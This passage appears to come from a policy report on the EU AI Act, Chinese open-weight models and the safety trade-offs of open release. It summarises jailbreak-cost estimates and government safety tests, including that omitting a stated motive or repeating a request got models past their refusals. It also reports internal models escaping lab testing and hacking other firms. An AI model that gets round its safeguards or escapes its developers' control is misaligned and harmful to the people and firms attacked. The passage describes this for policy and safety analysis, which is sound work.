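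The timing of Tencent's return is also hard to explain if the AI Act was keeping it away, because the company was promoting Hy3 in Europe in August 2026, the month the Commission gained the power to fine model providers. Commercial reasons explain the return better. Tencent now sells hosted access to Hy3 and a set of office tools that run on it, and its cloud business has customers in Europe. Its Chinese rivals were already offering their models there under permissive licences. V, the profit Tencent expects from the EU in the earlier calculation, has probably risen.

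One company's licences show that an exclusion clause is easy to add and remove, so a developer can use one while it waits to see what the law means. They are not enough to predict what other developers will do.

### Letters to companies without a European office

Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* describes the AI Office's first formal requests for information, sent on 24 August 2026. Some developers of the most advanced models had to explain how they prevent people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor use after release. More than 30 companies had to explain how they comply with the copyright rules. The Commission chose companies that had not published a training summary or had not answered its informal questions.

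The Commission has not named the recipients but has said they are located across the world, according to The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026).

Some of them are very likely Chinese, because Chinese developers fit the Commission's criteria well. The AI Accountability Lab, a Dublin research group, searched for training summaries that summer. Its *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reports only one from a Chinese developer, MiniMax, and none from DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent, Xiaomi or Huawei, although all six had recently released models.

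Chinese developers published no summaries, and those from Western developers were vague. AIAL mostly gave the Western summaries a C for transparency and between C- and D for usefulness. The researchers could not find a summary for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and no developer had named the specific websites it crawled.

MiniMax is a useful exception because it publishes weights and earns most of its revenue outside China. The earlier calculation implies that such a company will comply with a duty that costs little to meet, while a developer with little to lose in Europe will not.

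A company that ignores a formal request gets another one, and can then face a fine for not answering. This seems unlikely to work against a company whose offices, staff and bank accounts are all in China. China's Data Security Law also forbids companies from giving data stored in China to foreign law enforcement bodies without official approval. It is unclear whether that covers a request from the AI Office, but it would give a Chinese company an excuse not to answer.

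The open-source exemption makes enforcement even harder. Mätzler, whose firm represents foreign providers in the EU, says the AI Office expects providers to have appointed a representative by now. But a foreign developer of an open-source model below the top tier does not need one, so the office has nobody in Europe to contact about a missing training summary.

The office is also short of staff. McNeil (2026) reports in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* that it was adding 38 people to monitor companies including OpenAI and DeepSeek. These may be largely the same people as the 36 in its evaluation unit. Either figure is about one person for each company that received a letter.

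The Commission does not appear to have fined any model provider yet, but that is weak evidence of its intentions. Lawfare compares the AI Office with the Commission team that enforces the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. That team opened proceedings against X within months and imposed no fines in its first year, but platforms began to take the law more seriously once the Commission started asking questions and publishing preliminary findings. The comparison is weaker for Chinese laboratories, because X has European users and advertisers to lose.

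Chinese developers have signed very few foreign commitments. None was on the first list of signatories to the EU's Code of Practice, according to TechInformed, and none is on the current list. 虎嗅's *欧盟的“有条件需要”* (2026) reports that a legal commentary could find only one Chinese signatory to the separate EU code for labelling AI-generated content, the computer maker Lenovo. Zhipu and MiniMax did sign the safety commitments from the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, which have no legal force.

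### Italy's order against DeepSeek

In January 2025, the chatbot from the Chinese developer DeepSeek became one of the world's most popular apps. The Italian data protection authority asked the companies behind it what they did with users' data. They replied that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. On 30 January the authority ordered them to stop processing Italians' data.

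The app had already disappeared from the Italian app stores of Apple and Google, but the order had no effect on DeepSeek's weights. Anyone in Italy could still download them from Hugging Face, and other companies were offering the model on their own servers. TrustAtlas' *Procurement Pack*, a guide for companies that buy AI, advises against the hosted service because it stores data in China, but treats running the weights locally as a separate decision with a different risk.

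If a company in Milan runs DeepSeek's model on its own computers, it sends no data to China. The company still has to follow the GDPR, and the European data protection authorities said in December 2024 that unlawful training can affect whether other companies may lawfully use a model. In principle, a regulator could therefore act against the Milan company, but it would have to pursue such companies one at a time.

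Regulators have more influence over a developer that wants to keep a hosted service running. In January 2026 Italy's competition authority closed a separate case against DeepSeek after the company made binding promises to warn users more clearly that its answers could be wrong. A year earlier, DeepSeek had told another Italian regulator that European law did not apply to it. The promises required little of DeepSeek, but it would not have made them if it did not care about Italy.

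Regulators can also approach the companies that distribute a model. In June 2025 Berlin's data protection commissioner reported DeepSeek's app to Apple and Google as illegal content under the Digital Services Act. A regulator might try the same with weights on Hugging Face, which has a large office in Paris. That would make a model harder to find but would not remove copies people already have, and Chinese sites such as ModelScope would still offer it.

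### Why Chinese developers publish their weights

Alibaba released its first open Qwen model in August 2023, and DeepSeek released its first models that November. The EU adopted the AI Act in 2024, and its duties on model providers began in August 2025. The Act therefore cannot have started these companies' open releases, though it could have encouraged later ones.

DeepSeek has committed to releasing its weights and the code for running them under the MIT licence. It restated its reasons in a risk policy on 3 December 2026. According to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), the company believes that open release speeds up research, supports economic innovation and lets outsiders inspect how a model behaves. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, gave more practical reasons in a 2024 interview with the Chinese outlet 36Kr, arguing that keeping a model closed protects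 a company only briefly, and that openness wins respect and helps attract talented people.

A company's own account of its motives is likely to be flattering, and Chinese developers also have commercial reasons to release models openly. Tencent gives Hy3 away and sells cloud services around it. Open weights help Chinese companies reach Western customers who would not send their data to a server in China. American restrictions on chip exports also limit how many users a Chinese developer can serve itself, which makes it more attractive to let other companies run the model.

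The case for blaming the AI Act rests on the exemption and the difficulty of enforcement. The exemption saves developers little money. Documentation for a small model might cost 30,000 euros, on the assumption used earlier, and a representative adds to that. Nobody who has spent 20 million euros on training gives the model away to save that much. The exemption also ends at 10^25 FLOP, so it does not cover the most capable models, which are the ones critics worry about.

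DeepSeek's behavior does not fit the better argument, that developers release weights because this makes the rules harder to enforce. The company offers Europeans a hosted service as well as weights. If it published weights to escape European law, one would expect it to close the hosted service, which is the part regulators can block. Its lack of offices and assets in Europe protects it, and would do so even if its models were closed.

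European law probably affects which form of a Chinese model Europeans use. A hospital in Munich can't easily justify sending patient records to a server in Hangzhou, but it can run the same model on its own servers if the weights are open. Data protection law therefore steers European organisations toward open weights, which gives Chinese companies some incentive to publish them. Nobody seems to have measured how much this matters to developers, for whom Europe is one market among many.

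The AI Act is more likely to affect American and European companies, because they have more to lose in Europe. None of them is known to have released a model openly to escape the Act's duties. Meta is the clearest case of a company that changed an open release because of European law, and it did so by withholding the licence from Europeans.

### Why European companies use Chinese models

Price is one of the main attractions. The Estonian company Floxy cut its costs by about 92% by moving to DeepSeek-V3, and the assistant company Lindy cut the cost of running its models by about 95% by moving from Anthropic's Claude to DeepSeek-V4, according to 虎嗅. Lindy is based in San Francisco, so savings on this scale are not limited to Europe. Companies that saved less are less likely to publicise their savings.

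The AI Act cannot explain a price difference of that size. A leading laboratory spends so little on compliance compared with computing that passing the whole cost on to customers would barely change its prices.

Control is another reason, because a company that has downloaded a model can keep using it even if the developer changes its prices, retires the model or goes out of business. Siemens has expanded its work with Alibaba's cloud business and is building Qwen into the software that manufacturers use to manage their products.

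Control became more important in June 2026, when a US government order led Anthropic to switch off its newest models for everyone. Alicia García Herrero, an economist at the think tank Bruegel and the bank Natixis, argued afterwards that Chinese open models had never been so attractive to Europeans. At that month's G7 summit, French president Emmanuel Macron warned Donald Trump and the heads of AI companies that cutting off access overnight would hurt the companies as well as their customers.

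An extraterritorial rule does seem to be pushing Europeans toward open-weight models, but the rule is American. It is unclear how far it has pushed them, because the evidence is limited to statements and a handful of companies, many of which would have been tempted by the price anyway.

### How far behind the open models are

The leakage matters more if open models are nearly as good as closed ones, and by August 2026 some Chinese open models had that reputation. AIAL cites press reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3 was comparable to the larger American models, and that other Chinese companies had released open-weight models seen as about as good as American ones.

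DeepSeek's risk policy of December 2026 is more cautious, placing the strongest open-weight models a step below the leading closed ones. General benchmarks may overstate the abilities of open models, since developers know which tests customers look at. Comparisons of public models also leave out the stronger models that American laboratories keep in-house or share only with selected partners.

A small gap between closed and open models limits what any rule on closed models can achieve. If a laboratory never released its best model in Europe, Europeans could soon download one about as capable.

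*Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) reports that models from Chinese developers accounted for about 17% of Hugging Face downloads in the year to August 2025, and models from American developers for about 16%. It was the first time Chinese developers had led. Most of the remaining downloads were of models from other countries, individuals, or groups with no clear nationality.

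Download counts are a rough guide to use because automated systems download the same model repeatedly, small models get more downloads than large ones, and the country recorded is the developer's rather than the user's. Later evidence supports the same conclusion, though. According to Lagonsin, Hy3 reached the top of the usage rankings on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models, within a week of its launch. OpenRouter's customers are not typical, because they can switch models easily and care a lot about price. Hy3 costs about 13 cents per million input tokens (a token is a short piece of text).

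### Chinese limits on open release

The strongest Chinese models may not stay open. On 16 October 2026 two Chinese ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies, including large models and agents, to the country's list of restricted exports. *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026) cites an account linked to the state broadcaster, which said the list would cover models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, models with more than 2 trillion parameters, and the world's ten most capable models. Companies would have to register before exporting a listed technology. DeepSeek and MiniMax had already registered and obtained permission to release models openly and license them abroad.

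The proposal would also ban the export of large models trained on what China classes as "core data", and restrict those trained on "important data" whatever their size. But it would not cover access through apps, websites or programming interfaces. A Chinese company with a restricted model could therefore sell Europeans a hosted service without an export licence, but would need permission to publish the weights. This would encourage hosted services over open release, the opposite of the incentive that critics see in the AI Act.

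Under its own policy, DeepSeek now approves hosted services and open weights separately. Before it publishes any model's weights, it tests the model without the safety filters that run on its servers, because those filters do not come with the weights. It then rates the model in four areas: cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, manipulation, and loss of control.

| Rating | Capability in the area | Can DeepSeek publish the weights? |
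|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Yes, after ordinary safety tests |
| L2 | Level with or above the strongest open-weight model, but below leading closed models | After extra risk analysis and safeguards, with approval from its ethics committee |
| L3 | Level with or above leading closed models | Only if the analysis shows a safety margin below DeepSeek's red lines, with the same approval |

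The ratings compare a model with its rivals, so a model rated L3 could drop to L2 a few months later if American companies release something better. A model that trails its rivals overall can still be L3 if it is unusually strong in a single area. The ethics committee has at least seven members from DeepSeek's own departments and brings in outside experts when it sees a need, according to 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*. DeepSeek relies on expert judgement instead of numerical limits and has not promised to publish its full analysis, so outsiders will find it hard to tell how strictly it applies the policy.

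If DeepSeek withheld the weights of a top model, European regulators would gain some influence over it. They could block a hosted service, as Italy did, and a model available only through DeepSeek's servers could not claim the open-source exemption. European companies that moved to Chinese weights to avoid depending on a foreign supplier would have to use an older model or depend on a foreign supplier again.

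## What the shifts mean for safety

The AI Act has probably caused little concentration among developers and little open release so far. Developers are concentrating because training is expensive, and Chinese companies are publishing weights for their own reasons. Stricter enforcement could increase either trend. How these trends affect safety depends on the kind of harm. Harm from everyday errors and scams grows with the number of people using an unsafe model, but a terrorist may need to use a capable model only once.

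### Fewer developers

A regulator can supervise five developers more closely than fifty, especially if it is as short of staff as the AI Office. Five developers could also agree more easily to slow down, but the frontier is already concentrated and its leaders are still racing. *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive asked Washington for an antitrust waiver in September, because competition law makes it harder for rivals to coordinate on safety. In July, more than a thousand employees of AI labs had called for a way to control the pace of AI development.

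Having only a few developers does not guarantee strong safeguards either. The nonprofit FAR.AI attacked four leading closed models under identical conditions and published the results in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). FAR.AI looked for universal jailbreaks, which are reusable tricks that get a model to answer more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in an area such as biology or hacking, and estimated what an attacker would have to spend to find one.

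| Model | Estimated cost of finding a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | None found; probably more than $14,000 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Under $300 |
| Grok 4.5 | $58 for all areas, $24 for hacking alone |

Google and xAI, which make the two weaker models, had signed the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice, though the Commission could not yet fine them. FAR.AI's estimates assume an attacker who makes little effort, and against some models an expert would find about ten times as many universal jailbreaks.

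When a few companies supply everyone, each failure affects more people. In June 2026, one American order took Anthropic's two newest models offline worldwide. Size and close attention do not prevent accidents. *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes how models from both companies got out of internal testing and hacked other firms.

A concentrated AI market also gives its leading companies more power. Anthropic decided which organizations could use Claude Mythos to find security holes in their own software. CEPS's *Why we have six months to regulate the AI* (2026), a commentary from a Brussels think tank, notes that early access went to companies such as Amazon, Apple and Nvidia. The EU's cybersecurity agency spent weeks asking for access. If only two or three companies supplied such models, governments would have fewer places to ask. But these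 are anecdotes, and there seems to be no measurement of how much power market concentration gives the leaders.

Outside researchers can send questions to a closed model but cannot look inside it, which weakens their scrutiny. To restore some access, *Position* (2025), a paper on frontier regulation, proposes that any laboratory releasing a frontier model also publish a much smaller "analog" model trained with the same data and objectives. Outsiders would search the small model for flaws, and the laboratory would apply what they learned to the large one. Some experiments have transferred safety fixes from small models to larger ones. The approach would probably work less well for dangerous abilities that appear only in the large model.

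### Weights that nobody can recall

A company that runs its own model can monitor its use, filter dangerous requests, ban users and switch the model off. A developer that publishes the weights gives up these options permanently, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* from the British government's AI Security Institute. The developer can still train the model to refuse harmful requests, but people who have the weights can often undo that training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that attackers may also study an open model to find weaknesses in similar closed ones.

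Several groups tested the safeguards of leading Chinese open-weight models in 2026. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), covers a model that was probably the strongest open one when it came out in June. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, the nonprofit SaferAI tested the same model. UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested a newer model, Kimi K3, in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

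| Model | Task | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (American test) | 30 openly malicious hacking requests | Refused most |
| GLM-5.2 (American test) | 10 tasks to turn a software flaw into a working attack | Refused none |
| GLM-5.2 (American test) | Sensitive biology questions | Answered far more than US models, fewer than other Chinese ones |
| GLM-5.2 (SaferAI) | Offensive hacking and dual-use biology | Refused none |
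| DeepSeek V4-Pro (British test) | Short hacking tasks | Refused occasionally, but gave in when testers repeated the request |
| Kimi K3 (joint test) | Building exploits and attacking a simulated network | Safeguards did not stop it from trying |

GLM-5.2 refused requests with an obviously criminal purpose but helped with much the same work when the request did not mention one, so an attacker only has to leave out the motive. The American testers call their results a lower bound because they used only prompts and did not edit the weights to remove refusals. Other Chinese models did worse. An American analyst reports in Just Security that one DeepSeek model complied with every CAISI request for help with hacking and online scams.

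Weak safeguards matter less if the model is not very good at hacking, and in July 2026 the open models were well behind. Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in an attack on a simulated company network, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, and finished the attack once in ten attempts. In a separate test on 41 flaws in browser software, it never gained full control of the program, while the best models did so on an average of 20. The simulated network had no active defenders, so the one success overstates what Kimi K3 could do to a well-run company.

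Attackers do not always need the best model, though. When a software maker publishes the code for a security fix before users have installed it, attackers can use the fix to find the flaw. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, its researchers used GLM 5.3, a later open model, to turn such fixes for Firefox into working one-click attacks on six releases, for about $1,000 each.

*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that restricting open weights would not solve the safety problem, because fine-tuning can also strip the safeguards from closed models. In 2024, researchers did this to both the open Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 Turbo, which OpenAI let customers fine-tune. That result and the easy jailbreaks of Grok show that closed models are not safe by default. But OpenAI can inspect the fine-tuning data, close the account or end the service, and nobody has that control over downloaded copies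 of an open model.

Open release also has safety benefits. AISI uses open weights in some of its own research on what happens inside models. Defenders can run an open model on private servers without sending anyone their secrets. Open models can also cost less to run, for attackers as well as defenders. A long test run on the simulated network cost about $85 with a Claude model and an estimated $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though Claude got further.

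Developers could build protection into the weights, but the methods are at an early stage. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes a promising experiment in which researchers removed text about biological hazards from the training data. The resulting model was more than ten times as resistant to relearning the material as models given safety training after their initial training. The best methods for making a finished model forget something stop working after a few hundred steps of hostile fine-tuning.

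As of August 2026, OpenAI's gpt-oss was the only leading open-weight model whose developer had reported trying to fine-tune it for harm before release, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026). The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) would make such tests necessary and give auditors full access to the weights. European law could require this of providers it can reach, but it would be voluntary for a developer in Hangzhou with no European business.

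### When leakage cancels a rule

Suppose that regulated ("covered") models account for 80% of all AI use and unregulated ones for 20%. Let the average harm from covered use be 1.0, and let uncovered use be one and a half times as harmful. All the numbers in this example are invented. Total risk is the average weighted by use:

0.8 × 1.0 + 0.2 × 1.5 = 1.10

A new rule then cuts the covered models' risk to 0.7. If nobody switches models, the total falls to 0.56 + 0.30 = 0.86.

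But the rule may also make covered models dearer, slower to arrive or more likely to refuse. Let x be the share of all use that moves to uncovered models as a result. Each unit of use that moves goes from a risk of 0.7 to a risk of 1.5, which adds 0.8:

Total risk = 0.86 + 0.8x

If 30% of all use moves (x = 0.30), the total returns to 1.10. At that point, 37.5% of the people who used covered models have left them. If only 5% of all use moves, the total is 0.90 and the rule keeps most of its benefit.

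The break-even point depends heavily on how dangerous the uncovered models are:

| Risk of uncovered models | Share of all use that must move to cancel the gain |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | 80% (everyone) |
| 1.5 | 30% |
| 3.0 | about 10% |

A stricter rule can leave total risk no lower than a milder one. If it cuts covered risk to 0.5 instead of 0.7 but moves 20% of all use to uncovered models instead of 5%, covered models keep 60% of use and uncovered models rise to 40%. Total risk is then 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 1.5 = 0.90, the same as under the milder rule.

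x counts only usage that moves because of the rule. The companies that switched to DeepSeek to cut their costs by more than 90% would have had that incentive without the AI Act, and GovAI found no strong evidence that the Act had delayed a release. The Act's x is therefore probably far below 30% so far. The example also assumes that the people who move are typical users. If they are mostly people whose requests a safer model refuses, total harm rises faster than 0.8x implies.

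### One model is enough for a catastrophe

The weighted average works for harms that grow with use, such as bad medical advice or insecure code, but it fails for a group that wants to release a pathogen or shut down a power grid. In that case, as a speaker put it in the *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025 Opening Remarks*, "we're only as safe as the least safe model". Such a group tries several models and keeps the one that helps most, whatever its market share.

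In the example, the relevant figure is then the highest risk of any model the attacker can get, not the average. That figure is 1.5 before the rule and remains 1.5 after it, whether x is zero or 30%. The rule has not helped, but the ordinary customers who moved have not made a catastrophe more likely either.

The result changes when a covered model is the most dangerous one. Suppose a laboratory builds a closed model that would score 3.0 without safeguards, and the rule makes the laboratory add safeguards that lower the score to 1.0. The maximum falls from 3.0 to 1.5 and stays there until somebody publishes an open model as dangerous as the closed one. This is closer to the situation in 2026, when the best closed models were months ahead of the open ones at hacking. One developer could undo the protection by publishing one frontier model, even if hardly anybody else used the model.

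Risk depends on more than the worst available model. Many attackers are lazy or unskilled and will use whatever is at hand, so the number of weak models also matters. So does an attacker's budget, since running a very large open model takes expensive hardware. A catastrophe could also start with a model escaping from a laboratory, in which case the public availability of weights would matter little.

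### How a weak rule can lower safety

A rule can reduce safety even if nobody evades it. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, show this with a game between a regulator, a generalist that builds a general-purpose model, and a specialist that adapts it for a particular use, such as medical screening. They move in this order:

1. The regulator announces a minimum level of safety for the generalist, the specialist or both.
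2. The two companies agree on how to split the revenue.
3. The generalist decides how safe to make the model and pays for that.
4. The specialist adds more safety, or none, and pays for what it adds.
5. They sell the product and share the revenue. If either walks away, both earn nothing.

In the simplest version, revenue equals the safety of the finished product, and each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds. If the two companies split the revenue equally, each adds 0.25, because beyond that point the extra cost exceeds its half of the extra revenue. The product's safety is then 0.50, and each company earns 0.25 − 0.0625 = 0.1875.

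Now the regulator requires the specialist to deliver a safety level of at least 0.49. The generalist can stop spending on safety, because the specialist must make up the difference. Providing all the safety costs the specialist 0.49² = 0.2401, just under its revenue of 0.245, so it stays in business with almost no profit. The generalist earns 0.245 without spending anything on safety, and the product is slightly less safe than it was without the rule.

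The generalist can leave the work to someone else only because the legal minimum guarantees that it will be done. Without the rule, a specialist working alone would stop at 0.25, and the generalist's half of the revenue would be only 0.125.

The same formulas give the outcome for other minimums, still with an equal split:

| Minimum for the specialist | Safety the generalist adds | Safety of the product |
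|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 |
| 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 |
| 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.60 |

A very weak rule changes nothing and a strong one improves safety, but minimums between 0.375 and 0.50 reduce it, by about a quarter at worst. When Laufer and colleagues let the companies bargain over the revenue split with a minimum of 0.49, the generalist takes about 88% of the revenue and contributes half of the safety, but the product's safety is still only 0.49.

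They prove that some weak minimum backfires for any split in which both companies get a share of the revenue. The proof depends on several assumptions:

- Each extra unit of safety costs more than the one before.
- Safer products earn more.
- The specialist always obeys the rule.
- The specialist can make up for whatever the generalist leaves out.

The last two are doubtful for AI. A maker of medical software can filter a model's answers, but it cannot remove the model's knowledge of pathogens. Customers often cannot tell how safe a model is, so companies may earn little from safety. If they earn nothing from it, they provide none without a rule, and a minimum that they obey can only raise safety. A generalist that cuts corners on safety might also lose its specialists to a competitor, which the basic game leaves out.

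Binding both companies works much better. If the generalist must reach 0.5 and the specialist 1.0, safety doubles to 1.0 and each company earns 0.25, more than without any rule. A private promise could not achieve this, because the specialist moves last and would profit by adding less than it had agreed. The law makes the promise believable, which may be one reason some companies ask for regulation.

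The AI Act will bind both model developers and the firms that build on their models once the high-risk rules start in December 2027. Leakage can undo this. If a firm in Lyon builds a hiring tool on a model from a developer that the Commission cannot reach, the law in practice binds only the firm, and that can backfire. Developers that give their weights away are a partial exception, because they get no share of the firm's revenue and so already had no reason to spend money on the tool's safety.

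### What the proposed remedies would fix

Scaling duties to a company's size would spare small developers the fixed costs that favour the largest labs, but it could also exempt developers of very important models. Z.ai, which makes GLM-5.2, had revenue of $105 million in 2025, according to CAISI. That is about a fifth of the $500 million threshold for the heavier duties in California and New York.

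Scaling duties to capability works better against catastrophic misuse, since the danger comes from what a model can do. But models with a given capability keep getting cheaper to build, so a rule aimed at a fixed level of hacking skill would cover hundreds of developers in a few years, and later anyone with a good gaming computer.

Exemptions for open models also affect what developers publish. *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Qiu, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) describes a developer that chooses how open to make its model and pays a regulatory cost if the model does not meet the legal definition of open source. Even without regulation, developers of strong models tend to keep them closed because they can sell access. Developers of weaker models gain from partial openness, since other companies then improve the model. An exemption is therefore unlikely to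 persuade a leading laboratory to publish its best models, and the AI Act's exemption does not cover the top tier.

Duties on hosts would cover models whose developers regulators cannot reach. CEPS calls platforms such as GitHub and Hugging Face the chokepoint for model files and wants the EU to impose obligations on them. A platform could require test results before it lists a powerful model. Companies that run open models for customers could monitor use and filter requests, as closed developers do. These measures would make everyday use safer and reduce x in the leakage example, but they would not stop a determined attacker, who can get the file from a mirror site and run it privately.

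Duties on downstream companies also fail to reach criminals, who do not register as such companies. These duties could backfire if they are weak and the developer has none. *The Open-Weight Paradox* suggests making companies that deploy modified models liable, under the EU's product liability rules, for the damage those models cause. This would give a careful company a reason to test its changes, and perhaps to choose a model whose developer has done some testing.

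A safe harbour is a promise not to penalise companies that follow a recognised standard. It would help small developers most, because their main fear is a ruinous fine for an honest mistake. The Commission considers the Code of Practice when setting fines, but signing it gives no immunity. The danger is that developers do no more than the standard requires, as happens with the minimum in the backfiring game. FAR.AI has proposed a minimum standard made up only of defences that some developers already use, and says that meeting it would not prove a model secure. A lawmaker could make meeting such a standard a condition for a safe harbour, provided someone keeps it up to date. A separate safe harbour for outside researchers who break safeguards to report weaknesses would restore some of the scrutiny that closed models lack.

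Under mutual recognition, regulators would accept each other's tests, so a developer would not have to pay for the same evaluation in Brussels, London and Seoul. This would lower the fixed cost of entering several markets, which would help mid-sized developers that want to sell abroad. The joint British and American test of Kimi K3 shows that two governments can at least agree on methods. But companies would have a reason to take their tests to the most lenient regulator, so mutual recognition needs a shared minimum standard. It would also not address developers that seek no regulator's approval.

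Only an international agreement could bind every developer able to build a dangerous model, including those in China. In essays published by Brookings, American and Chinese experts have discussed whether their governments could cooperate against misuse of AI by criminals and terrorists. In September 2026, Hall reported in *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety* that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping were set to discuss AI safety. China has its own reasons to keep its strongest models from spreading, as its proposed export controls suggest. Some in Washington oppose cooperation. An analyst writing in Just Security wants the United States to "degrade China's AI developers".

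Even a signed treaty would be hard to enforce. The Knight First Amendment Institute has published an argument that nuclear weapons controls were at least partly enforceable because the weapons need enriched uranium, which is scarce and hard to make. But an AI model is a file that can be copied. The large computing clusters that train the newest models are easier to find than a copied file, so an agreement could probably limit who builds the next frontier model better than it could control copies of the last one.

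### Time for defenders

If a capability will spread regardless of the law, the months before it spreads are valuable time to prepare. Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, calls them an "adaptation buffer". Closed models show what attackers will soon be able to do, so society can patch software, train the operators of power grids and hospitals, screen orders for synthetic DNA and stockpile protective equipment. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) had made a similar case for adapting to AI as well as restricting it. Toner supports modest delays to open release because they lengthen the buffer, but considers permanent restriction both unworkable and a threat to freedom.

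For hacking, AISI put the gap at four to seven months in mid-2026, down from six to ten months in most of 2025. The joint test of Kimi K3 in July suggests that the gap still matters, since the best closed models were still far better at building attacks. Uren (2026) had argued in June that progress in open-weight models had made the debate over withholding Claude Mythos moot. That same week, the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the US, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) were urging organisations to prepare.

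The buffer protects only those who use it in time. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) models a developer that gives selected defenders a new model before publishing the weights. The early access helps only if the defenders finish putting the model to work before attackers get the capability elsewhere and before the public release. If defenders finish at an average rate of μ per month, attackers succeed at a rate of λ, and the release comes after τ months, the model's assumptions imply that the chance of being in time is

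μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ)).

With invented numbers:

| Defenders need, on average | Attackers need, on average | Public release after | Chance that defenders are in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 12 months | 6 months | 52% |
| 6 months | 12 months | 12 months | 63% |
| 3 months | 12 months | 6 months | 73% |

In this case, halving the time defenders need helps more than doubling the delay before release. Funding hospital security teams may therefore do more good than a stricter release rule.

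Withholding a model can even favour attackers, if criminals find a substitute before the defenders who were not selected for early access. It therefore matters who is selected. Amazon and Apple already have some of the best security teams in the world, while a regional water company has to wait for its software suppliers.

Epoch AI's Firefox experiment shows that when a browser maker publishes a fix two weeks before shipping it, anyone with an open model and about $1,000 has those two weeks to attack users who don't yet have the fix. Shipping fixes faster would shorten that period without any rule on AI.

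Toner does not claim that buffers will be enough. Buffers offer little protection against an AI system that acts against its own developers, and several new threats might arrive at once. Someone could also find a technique that suddenly makes a model already on thousands of computers much better at hacking, which would leave no buffer.
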